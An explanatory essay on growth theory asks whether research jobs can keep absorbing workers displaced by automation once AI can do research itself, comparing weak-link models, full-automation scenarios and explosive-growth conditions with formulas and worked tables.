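# Can Research Still Absorb Displaced Workers Once AI Does the Research?

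## How growth models link research jobs, ideas and wages

Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain why average incomes rise over decades and centuries. In many of its modern models, people either produce goods and services or do research, which yields the ideas that make everyone's work more productive. Production workers replaced by machines can move into research, and the economy then finds new ideas faster. The research buffer is this capacity of research to employ displaced workers and so increase the output of ideas.

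Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this because it can automate research as well as production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Whether research can still absorb displaced workers then depends on how new ideas arise and how research and production employers compete for the same people.

### From researchers to ideas

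Many people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of most economic goods. A firm that wants to give a million office workers a computer needs a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for building it into growth theory. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that, because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. In the simplest model, output equals the stock of ideas, A, multiplied by the number of people in production, so doubling A doubles what each of them produces.

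Growth in incomes then comes from growth in A, and the idea production function is the equation for how A grows:

new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × A^φ

R is research input. In the simplest models, it is the number of researchers. In others, it also includes laboratory equipment and compute, the computing capacity that AI systems use. The constant only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the number of ideas found each year rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas, but if λ is below 1, the ideas less than double because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

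The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing effects, and φ captures their net result. Past discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, and φ is positive if this effect dominates. But researchers may also find the obvious ideas early, leaving harder ones for later, much as each catch from a pond with only a hundred fish makes the next one harder. If this effect dominates, φ is negative.

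What matters for incomes is the percentage by which A grows, so the useful form of the equation divides both sides by A:

growth rate of ideas = constant × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, the stock of ideas A is in the denominator, so a larger stock makes any given percentage gain harder to achieve. This is true even when φ is zero and researchers find new ideas as easily as before. If a hundred researchers find 2 ideas a year, the stock grows by 2 percent a year when it contains 100 ideas and by 1 percent when it contains 200. Research productivity, the growth rate of ideas divided by research input, therefore halves when the stock doubles.

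The growth models of the early 1990s in effect set φ equal to 1. A then drops out of the equation and the growth rate depends on R alone, so adding researchers raises it permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that research effort in the industrialised countries had grown a great deal but growth rates had not risen with it. He kept the rest of Romer's model and let φ fall below 1. In the resulting semi-endogenous growth theory, ideas get harder to find and lasting growth needs research input that keeps growing.

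How much growth that input buys takes two steps to work out. If ideas are to grow at a steady rate, the top and the bottom of the fraction above must grow at the same pace. The top, R^λ, grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom, A^(1−φ), grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of ideas = γ × growth rate of research input, where γ = λ/(1−φ)

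If only people do research, research input cannot outgrow the population forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent. In the long run, ideas therefore grow at γ (gamma) times the rate of population growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put γ at about 0.35 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, so if the population grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by about 0.35 percent a year.

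William Nordhaus, who had derived a version of this in 1969, called it a "peculiar result". It makes sense because a larger population contains more potential discoverers, and nonrivalry lets everybody use what each of them finds. The relevant population is the world's, because ideas cross borders. Jones remarks that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from its own researchers. The formula also assumes that R consists of people. Machines and compute can multiply much faster than people, which is the main reason growth theorists are so interested in AI that does research.

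### A lasting gain in the level, a passing gain in growth

Suppose displaced workers enter research and stay, raising research input by 10 percent. Take λ to be 1 and 1−φ to be 2.86, the values that Korinek and colleagues use. At first the stock of ideas, A, is unchanged, so its growth rate rises by 10 percent, say from 1.00 to 1.10 percent a year. As the extra ideas accumulate, the remaining ones become harder to find. Each 1 percent by which A exceeds its old path lowers the growth rate by about 2.86 percent of its value. Once A is about 3.5 percent above the old path, this effect offsets the contribution of the extra researchers, and growth returns to 1.00 percent a year. A lasting 10 percent rise in research input therefore produces a lasting rise of about 3.5 percent in the stock of ideas, and γ is the ratio between the two, here about 0.35.

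The boost can take a long time to fade. Jones calculates that if growth temporarily jumps from its normal rate of 1 percent a year to 2 percent, it takes 14 years to fall halfway back when 1−φ is 3, which is close to the value for the whole economy. If 1−φ were 1, it would take 41 years.

The gain is slow for the same reason. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues simulate, AI enriches the economy enough by 2030 to make research input roughly a third larger than it would have been without AI. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher. The ideas that a bigger research sector eventually produces are therefore little help to someone who loses a job this decade, and the jobs in research matter more.

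Temporary gains still matter, because the share of people doing research can keep rising for a long time, and each rise starts a new temporary boost to growth. By Jones's rough accounting, the growing share of the population in research contributed about 0.7 percentage points of the 2 percent a year by which American income per person has grown since the 1950s. Population growth, the only source that can last forever in the theory, contributed 0.3 points. Movement into research has therefore already contributed much of economic growth, although so far rising demand for research has driven that movement more than job losses elsewhere have.

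### One wage and two kinds of work

In these models, pay draws people into research. In the market equilibrium that Jones works out, research firms hire until the wage equals the value of the ideas one more researcher would find, and goods producers hire until the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Workers move to whichever job pays more, so the two wages end up equal. When machines take over part of production, the wage there falls relative to output, research pays more, and people move into it until the wages are equal again.

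Jobs that pay the same can differ in their value to society. Research firms capture only part of what their ideas are worth to everyone else, and they ignore how a discovery helps later researchers. They also ignore duplicated work, which makes research less valuable to society. Based on studies of the returns to research, Jones judges that society gains substantially more from it than the firms that fund it do. If that is right, a displaced worker who becomes a researcher adds more to the economy than the salary suggests, which is much of the reason to care about the buffer.

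One common wage is enough to work out how people divide between the two activities. Let θ be the labour share in research, the part of research spending that goes to people's wages, and let ℓ be the labour share in production. The wage multiplied by the number of people in research equals θ × research spending. The wage multiplied by the number of people in production equals ℓ × production spending. Dividing one by the other removes the wage and leaves the research employment ratio:

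L_research / L_production = (θ × research spending) / (ℓ × production spending)

Korinek and colleagues put American research spending at 3.5 percent of GDP and the labour share of the economy at 60 percent. The table uses those figures, with θ also assumed to be 0.6, and shows what happens when automation changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Research, % of spending | θ | ℓ | Research employment ratio | People in research per 1,000 workers |
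|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6% | 35 |
| Machines take over half of labour's share in production | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.3% | 68 |
| Machines take over most of research too | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2% | 12 |
| The same, with a larger research budget | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.6% | 35 |

Moving from the first row to the second is the research buffer in operation. The research budget has not changed, but the wage has nearly halved relative to output per worker, so the same money hires almost twice as many people. If research input rose in the same proportion, a γ of 0.35 would leave the stock of ideas about 26 percent higher in the long run. (Real research also needs equipment, so the true gain would be smaller.)

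The buffer is also small. Only 33 workers in every 1,000 have moved, even after a much larger fall in ℓ than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where the economy-wide labour share drops to 45 percent by 2030. Everyone else is still in production, where wages have fallen relative to output.

In the third row, AI has reached research, and 90 percent of the research budget now goes to machines, compute and other things that are not wages. Research employs about a third as many people as it did at the start. It may well be producing more ideas than ever, since whoever controls the budget presumably bought the machines because they were better value. So research can stop absorbing displaced workers while progress speeds up. Research would have to take nearly 10 percent of all spending, instead of 3.5 percent, to employ as many people as before.

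*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) separates the automation of production from the automation of research because the two affect growth differently. People move towards research only while production is automated faster than research, or while research spending rises enough to make up the difference.

Some models settle the race by assumption. In the model that Korinek and colleagues built, research is a fraction of GDP and uses the same mix of labour and capital as the rest of the economy, so θ falls in step with ℓ. AI therefore leaves the research employment ratio unchanged. The research share of GDP rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI. The model cannot be used to find out whether displaced workers will find places in research, because its structure fixes the answer in advance.

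The ratio is an accounting identity that holds if all workers earn the same wage. It doesn't predict θ, ℓ or the research budget. In practice, researchers earn more than the average worker. If they earned twice as much, the starting ratio would be 1.8 percent instead of 3.6 percent, but automation would still double it as long as the wage premium stayed the same.

The premium might not stay the same, because assuming a single wage ignores who can do the work. Chu, Cozzi and colleagues (2019), in *Should the Government Subsidize Innovation or Automation?*, instead give low-skill and high-skill workers separate wages. Low-skill workers only produce goods, while high-skill workers divide their time between inventing products and automating industries, so automation moves no production workers into research. Even in models with a single wage, that wage usually describes where the economy settles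 in the long run. Korinek and colleagues let pay differ between occupations during the transition. In their model, unemployed workers in normal times search only 17 percent as effectively outside their old group of occupations as inside it.

### Tasks and weak links

The tasks within jobs help explain why θ and ℓ move. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reviewing a contract, and a job or research project consists of many tasks. Automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, it happens when a machine does more of the task per dollar of rent than a worker does per dollar of wages. AI can also make workers faster at tasks they keep, which economists call augmentation. The difference matters for the labour share because automation shifts the whole wage bill for a task to capital, however small the saving that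 prompted the switch.

What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can largely replace another. When σ is below 1, a missing task holds back the whole, and the scarce task is a weak link. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. With two equally important tasks, that value makes total output the harmonic mean of the two:

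output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here a is the amount of one task and b the amount of the other. If both are 1, output is 1. If machines do ten times as much of the first task while people do the second at the old rate, output rises only to about 1.8. However much of the first task machines do, output can't rise above 2 while b stays at 1.

In a competitive market, each of the two tasks initially takes half of all spending. Once machines supply ten times as much of the first task, its price has fallen so far that it takes only 9 percent, and the other 91 percent goes to the people who do the second. Automation therefore cuts the labour share when a machine takes over a task, but may then raise it again as machines improve and the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck. Similarly, θ could fall a long way and then recover, but only if some essential part of research still needs people.

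Economists and AI researchers disagree about which of these futures is likely and who could take the jobs in either. Some expect research to keep needing people because its progress may be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, as Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for growth in general. Others expect AI to do the research without people, so that ideas arrive faster but displaced workers can no longer find research jobs. Still others think few displaced workers could become researchers anyway, so research would absorb few of them however much of it AI takes over.

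## The view that research will go on needing people

Some economists expect AI to take over much of research and still leave plenty of work for people. They argue that research can be limited by its weak links. If σ is below 1, the tasks AI can't do become scarce, and research money moves towards the people who do them. Research could then go on employing displaced workers, and each of them might add more than before.

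Aghion and colleagues applied this logic to the economy as a whole. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. Automating more tasks lowers labour's share of income, while cheaper machines raise it, and the two effects can balance. Workers then keep earning about two-thirds of all income while doing almost none of the tasks.

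That balance depends on the pace of automation. The three economists chose a pace at which it would hold, and they admit that economists don't know enough to predict the real one. They find that the same bottlenecks in research can keep growth from exploding. They also warn that if some steps of innovation need people, AI could slow or even end growth by helping rivals take an innovator's profits, which would discourage investment in human research. Researchers whose work is essential could still go without jobs if nobody can profit from employing them.

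### What displaced researchers add

Suppose that AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of research spending, and then becomes good and cheap enough to do them in unlimited quantity. If all tasks have equal weight, they combine into research input like this:

research input = (sum over all tasks of x^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here x is the amount of a task that gets done. For any σ below 1 the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks to zero as x grows without limit. In a competitive market, each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of spending. AI therefore removes a fraction s of the sum and leaves 1−s, and the outer exponent turns this into

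gain if the other tasks stay as they were = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, research input doubles. Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones considers AI replacing all cognitive labour, which he treats as half of the economy's inputs. GDP would then rise by 19 percent, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2. The 19 percent figure comes from the published version of his essay, which the journal's managing editor summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

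These gains are small partly because the calculation gives the displaced workers nothing to do. Suppose instead that the displaced researchers join the remaining tasks and are as good at them as the people already there. If people did all the research before, a fraction 1−s of them worked on those tasks, and now everyone does. Each remaining task gets 1/(1−s) times as much work, and research input rises by that factor again:

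gain if the displaced researchers join the other tasks = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, research input now rises by a factor of 4 instead of 2 because the displaced researchers move. If γ is 0.35, the stock of ideas would end up about 62 percent higher instead of 27 percent. Their move accounts for a larger share of the gain when the bottleneck is tighter. At σ = 0.3, unlimited AI in half of research raises research input by 35 percent if the displaced researchers stay idle and by 169 percent if they move.

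Once the automated tasks cost nothing, research input is proportional to the number of people doing the remaining tasks. In the example, each of them adds four times as much research input as they would have without AI, including any displaced production worker who can do those tasks.

Whether these workers will be hired in research depends on θ, the labour share in research. The table assumes a fixed research budget, a fixed wage and σ = 0.5. People do all the research at first, then AI takes over half of the tasks and later gets cheaper.

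| Cost of AI per automated task, compared with researchers | Share of the budget that goes to people (θ) | Researchers employed, if 100 at the start | Research input, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50 | 1.0 |
| A quarter | 67% | 67 | 1.8 |
| A hundredth | 91% | 91 | 3.3 |
| A ten-thousandth | 99% | 99 | 3.9 |
| Nothing | 100% | 100 | 4.0 |

Research employment first falls by half, then recovers almost fully as the machines' share of the budget dwindles. Research would therefore be least able to absorb displaced workers just after AI became good enough to compete, when production workers would be looking for research jobs alongside researchers who had just lost theirs. The budget might also grow, since each dollar buys up to four times as much research. A 50% larger budget would employ 50% more people at the same wage.

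### How tight the bottlenecks in research are

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's coauthors, applies this reasoning to a research team with a fixed budget that uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. His results follow the second formula because the team can redirect the money it saves.

About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than pay. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Even that overstates what AI could do, because much of the money goes to buildings, materials and instruments such as particle accelerators. If AI could perform only half of these non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

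AI speeds up research much more by taking over human tasks than by getting better at the tasks it already does. If AI and other machines became infinitely good at their present tasks and also took over a quarter of what human researchers do, progress would be four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast. To speed progress up tenfold, AI would need to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at its present ones. Under his formula for the labour share, people's share of the budget approaches 100 percent as the cost of machines approaches zero, even if people do only a tenth of their former tasks. On this account, ideas could arrive hundreds of times faster while research employed as many people as before.

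All of these figures assume that σ is 0.5 in research. The value comes from a study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated how the inputs of team members combine into results across hundreds of fields of science and invention. They found σ below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. This is the most direct evidence available for weak links in research, but the study looked only at how people combine with each other, so applying it to AI assumes that AI and people combine in the same way.

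History offers indirect support for this view. *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk published by the San Francisco Fed, points out that statistical software finishes in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economists use such software constantly, yet knowledge of the economy doesn't seem to grow ten times as fast as it did before the software, though this comparison is rough because nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. Similarly, drug design requires many steps after AlphaFold has predicted a protein's shape, and most of them are experiments.

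The argument is much weaker where the whole job happens on a computer. Benjamin Jones himself expects that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are thinking, but he expects more modest gains in drug development and particle physics. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that the benefits of AI tools differ between fields and between stages of research. They treat AI as a way to strengthen researchers' search through possible combinations and do not model full automation. If research does go on absorbing displaced workers, it may do so mostly in laboratories, where newcomers need equipment as well as a desk.

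When the talk's host remarked that being the bottleneck is a kind of job security, Benjamin Jones agreed, saying "Bottlenecks save labor." He added that researchers would stay fairly well paid as long as they still did some of the bottleneck tasks. But he also expects research teams to shrink, and he now gives AI some of the work he used to give research assistants. That is a problem for the idea that research can absorb displaced workers, because someone coming from another occupation is more likely to start as an assistant than as the person who chooses the question.

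### What past automation suggests

The economy has been handing tasks to machines for a long time, and Jones and Tonetti try to measure what this contributed to American growth after 1950. In their framework, a task switches to machines at the moment when a machine costs exactly as much as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine goes on improving much faster than a worker would have. They write the growth of productivity, meaning output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, as

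productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth consists of people getting better at their tasks plus any gains that have nothing to do with automation.

The estimate starts from the growth of labour-augmenting productivity, which makes each hour of work count for more. In American private business it grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Workers raised it by crowding onto the tasks that machines had not taken, as displaced researchers do in the second formula. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so with σ at 0.3 the crowding contributed 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year. That accounts for all of the growth and leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. Meanwhile, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The calculation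 also assumes that machines, on average, take over the tasks at which human work is most expensive.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but existing machines had improved as quickly as they did. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth, because even very good machines would have been held back by the tasks that people still did. So in the past, displaced workers contributed to growth by moving to tasks that machines could not yet do. However, the data cover industries such as farming, car making and retail, but not research.

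### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti model a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more research. As in Korinek and colleagues' model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so the research employment ratio never changes. The simulations can therefore show only how long the economy as a whole will keep needing people.

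In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 income per person is only 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. If machines eventually take over every task, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, and the model stops being usable. In a newer run that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth is 13 percent in 2040.

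What researchers earn in the long run depends on the last few tasks, because θ ends up wherever the labour share of the economy does:

- If machines can take over every task, the labour share falls to zero.
- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, it rises towards 100 percent, and growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.
- If the human tasks dwindle towards nothing but never disappear, it settles at about 64 percent.

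In the last case, the computer-industry simulation still produces explosive growth. The model therefore allows both explosive growth and well-paid human work, as long as people still do a small amount of essential work. Growth figures won't be enough to tell in time which case is true, because all three paths look the same for about 75 years in the simulation that continues past patterns.

The model also does not specify where the last human tasks would be. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a confused patient with dementia, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sport, none of which is research. If the lasting weak links are in hospitals and kindergartens, research would lose workers to those jobs instead of absorbing displaced ones.

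Research will go on needing people only if some essential part of it stays human. Charles Jones's example is that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He also notes that many inventions of the past 150 years automated parts of research by improving scientific tools, while American economic growth stayed near 2 percent a year. The share of people doing research rose over the same decades, so better tools did not make researchers redundant. But those tools did not propose hypotheses, so their history is weak evidence of how long that task will remain human.

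His slides contrast radiologists with Uber drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job. A self-driving car, however, does everything an Uber driver does and would push drivers' wages down. The case for the buffer requires that AI do only part of researchers' jobs, as with radiologists, for several decades.

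### New kinds of research work

People could also find places in research because the work itself changes. *The Race between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2015, an early version of a paper that appeared in 2018) distinguishes inventions that automate existing tasks from those that create new and more complex tasks, at which people are at first better than machines. Railways, for example, replaced the stagecoach but also created work for engineers, machinists, repairmen and conductors.

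In their model, automation and the invention of new tasks for people keep each other in balance. When automation runs ahead, wages fall relative to the cost of capital. Cheaper labour makes it less profitable to automate another task and more profitable to invent one that uses people. Inventors therefore shift toward creating new tasks, and employment and the labour share recover.

The evidence for this idea comes from data on job titles. In 2000, about 70 percent of software developer jobs had titles that were not in the 1990 index of occupations. Between 1980 and 2008, occupations with a one percentage point higher share of new job titles at the start of a decade grew about 0.44 percent more over that decade. The extra growth of occupations with many new titles accounts for 29 percent of all American job growth in the 1980s. These figures show that new work appeared on a large scale, but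 not that automation caused it.

Benjamin Jones reports the economist Bronwyn Hall's point that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics while people went on performing a high share of the important ones. New instruments created new things for physicists to do. AI could have a similar effect by producing more leads than laboratories can follow up. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known, and somebody has to make and test the promising ones. Because a single error can ruin a whole project, Jones also expects research teams to add checking tasks and divide them between people and AI.

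All of this relies on people being better than machines at tasks that nobody has done before. Acemoglu and Restrepo state this assumption openly, arguing that people differ from the horses that machines made redundant because people are better at new and complex tasks. An AI that learns a new task as quickly as a person does would remove that difference. In their model, the economy also settles at a lower labour share if automation becomes permanently easier to invent. Even where new tasks appear, skilled workers get them first, and others follow only once the work has become routine.

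The two arguments for human researchers also fit together less well than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because adding a task can easily lower output when every task is essential. They count new inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. So a new research task can create jobs just by adding another step that has to go right, without speeding up the search for ideas.

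### What critics say about the evidence

Much of the case depends on σ, which was estimated from decades in which machines took over tasks slowly. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because a survey of earlier studies found that value for the ease with which capital replaces labour. More recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, but they already include the effect of automation, so σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates. Jones and Tonetti also run a test on computers, a technology closer to AI. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as expected if σ is below 1.

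An error in σ would change the speed of these effects more than their direction. If σ in research were 0.75, unlimited AI in half of all research tasks would multiply research input by 16 instead of 4 once the displaced researchers had moved. People would still get the whole budget in the end, but more slowly: by the time AI cost a hundredth as much as researchers, θ would have recovered to 76 percent instead of 91 percent. The recovery fails altogether only if σ is 1 or higher.

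The automation figures are easier to dispute. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and to estimate what fraction of each was automated in various years since 1950. They had considered hiring research assistants but decided it would be too hard to keep them consistent. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and little would remain of the historical finding.

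The long-run forecast is even more fragile. It depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, and above 1 it explodes. The simulation that continues past patterns has a Φ of 0.95 and heads for growth of 19 percent a year in the distant future. Jones and Tonetti give a simple approximation, with all rates in percent a year:

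Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)) / GDP growth

They set the improvement of people at 0.5 percent a year and GDP growth at 3 percent. ChatGPT's estimate of 1.7 percent for the automation rate then gives a Φ just below 1. A rate of 1.75 percent would give 1, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in a chatbot's estimate could decide whether growth eventually explodes. Half the estimated rate would give 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3 percent a year. The next few decades depend much less on the estimate, because the economy approaches its long-run path slowly.

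The paper's numbers have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points a year or more in January 2026, and at 3 or more across the industries they studied in March. The economics student Pablo Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarized their February talk as attributing around half of past growth to automation, well below the 87 percent in the March draft. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, publish their prompts and plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the error. The two gain formulas depend only on σ and the share of spending that AI takes over, not on ChatGPT, so the case for bottlenecks in research would hold even if the historical accounting were wrong.

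Other critics think that the slow path follows from treating AI like earlier machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) mainly objects that the model contains only one kind of idea, which improves all tasks at once. Real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back, because that is where the profit is. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose number can grow with investment. Coey adds that AI may change λ and φ by helping scientists to search more efficiently and build on earlier work. But he also suggests that if people and AI did the bottleneck tasks together, better AI would make those people more productive instead of replacing them.

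The blog Bayesian Investor goes further, forecasting growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in the faster simulation. Its author argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when it began to apply what it learned on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the effect. The author expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whatever tasks growth requires, including physical ones. Weak links such as energy would remain, but hardly any would be human.

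Jones and Tonetti can answer part of this. In their faster simulation, they try to model a break with the past, and they regard their two simulations as extremes with reality somewhere between them. Charles Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. But neither answer settles what would hold research back. With σ at 0.5, a laboratory could be short of energy, compute or time on an instrument, and the money would then go to whoever supplied it. Weak links raise researchers' pay and preserve their jobs only when people do the scarce task.

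## The view that AI will do the research without people

Some economists consider a world where AI could do every research task, even if a few tasks took an enormous amount of compute. Research would then grow with the supply of compute, and the number of human researchers would hardly matter. Ideas might arrive far faster than today, but a displaced worker who joined research would add almost nothing. Economists who model such a world agree that progress would speed up, but they disagree about whether economic growth would explode.

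### Why scarcity might not protect researchers

If people's work limits the pace of research, their pay rises as machines expand everything else that goes into it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that this rising pay eventually makes it worth replacing them. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that artificial general intelligence exists, and defines it as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. Every task can then be done with a finite amount of compute.

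If people keep one essential research task while machines do the others, the human task becomes more valuable as compute grows each year, because machines do more work and people do not. Eventually the task is worth more than the compute that could do it, and the laboratory buys the compute. Needing more compute only delays this. If compute doubles every two years, a task that needs a thousand times as much compute as another is automated roughly 20 years later. Researchers keep their position permanently only if no amount of compute can do some essential task.

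Once machines can do everything, human and machine work simply add up:

research input = compute used for research + compute that would replace the human researchers

Suppose people and compute each provide half of research input today, compute doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same. People would then provide 3 percent of research input after ten years and 0.1 percent after twenty. Hiring 10 percent more researchers would raise research input by 5 percent today, by 0.3 percent after ten years and by 0.01 percent after twenty. In the weak-link calculations, moving displaced workers into the remaining tasks doubled the gain from AI, but here it would add very little.

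In Restrepo's model, displaced workers don't move into research, because he gives scientists and production workers separate skills. The formula for the research employment ratio shows what might happen in a market with one wage. If 3 percent of the research budget went to people and everything else stayed as it is today, about 2 workers in every 1,000 would do research, compared with 35 now. Even if research also took a quarter of all spending, the figure would be only 16.

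This calculation assumes that AI reaches research well before it reaches production. Trammell and Korinek give some reasons to expect that order. They cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which found that scientists and researchers were more exposed to language models than any of the other 10 groups of jobs it compared. They also point out that an AI's answer is information that anybody can copy, which suits research better than making things. But exposure means only that the software could help with the work, so the study doesn't show that AI could do the whole job.

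The supply of compute is also growing much faster than the supply of researchers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI used compute as efficiently as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, virtual researchers would outnumber today's human ones within three years even if only a tenth of the chips did research. By comparison, automating half of labour's share in production would nearly double the number of human researchers, but only once.

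### When full automation of research makes growth explode

For most of history, more output fed more people, who found more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop sped up growth over thousands of years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The loop ended in the late nineteenth century because extra output no longer led to more people. AI could restart it, since a richer economy can always buy more machines to do its research.

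Aghion and colleagues worked out what happens if machines, including compute, do all the research while people still produce the goods. Call the stock of machines K, and take λ to be 1. The idea production function becomes

growth rate of ideas = constant × K / A^(1−φ)

The economy pays for K out of its output, and output is the stock of ideas, A, multiplied by the number of people in production. If K keeps pace with output, A appears above the line as well as below it, and part of it cancels:

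growth rate of ideas = constant × people in production × A^φ

Each new idea still lowers the growth rate if φ is negative, but raises it if φ is positive. With φ = 0.5 and a constant number of people, the growth rate of A rises by a factor of 1.4 every time A doubles, so each doubling takes only 71 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes 7, the third takes 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 34 years. Output in the model becomes infinite at that date, which economists call a singularity. In reality K takes time to build and lags behind output, but Aghion and colleagues prove that a positive φ still leads to a singularity.

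However, φ seems to be negative. With 1−φ at 2.86, φ is −1.86. When λ differs from 1, an explosion requires γ to exceed 1, far above the estimate of 0.35.

When ideas increase by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent and funds 1 percent more research input, which eventually raises ideas by another 0.35 percent. That increase leads to another 0.12 percent, and so on. These additional rounds shrink toward zero and add about 0.5 percent in total. If γ were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

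This is why Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone may not be enough. With γ at about a third, fully automating research raises the long-run growth rate of ideas only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population stopped growing, the growth of ideas would still fade.

However, they add two qualifications that make the result less reassuring. First, a huge temporary surge in growth could come before this modest long-run rate. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP, so the economy could put much more into automated research before running short of anything else. At a γ of 0.35, a tenfold rise in research input would eventually make the stock of ideas 2.2 times as large, equal to 80 years of growth at 1 percent a year. Second, a surge of that size might also produce the machines that take over production,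 which would change the long-run calculation.

Suppose machines do a fraction m of production. A 1 percent gain in ideas then raises output by 1/(1−m) percent. The increase in output exceeds 1 percent because some of the extra output goes into more production machines, which raise output again. The table shows how this strengthens the loop when machines do all the research and γ is 0.35.

| Share of production that machines do (m) | Further ideas that a 1% gain in ideas leads to | Total gain after all rounds |
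|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 1.5% |
| 40%, about the share of income that capital earns today | 0.58% | 2.4% |
| 65% | 1.00% | No limit |
| 80% | 1.75% | No limit |

Growth therefore explodes once m and γ add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) find the same rule in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They estimate γ at 0.32, which puts the threshold for m at 68 percent of production. They consider this a fairly strong argument for explosive growth because it holds even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

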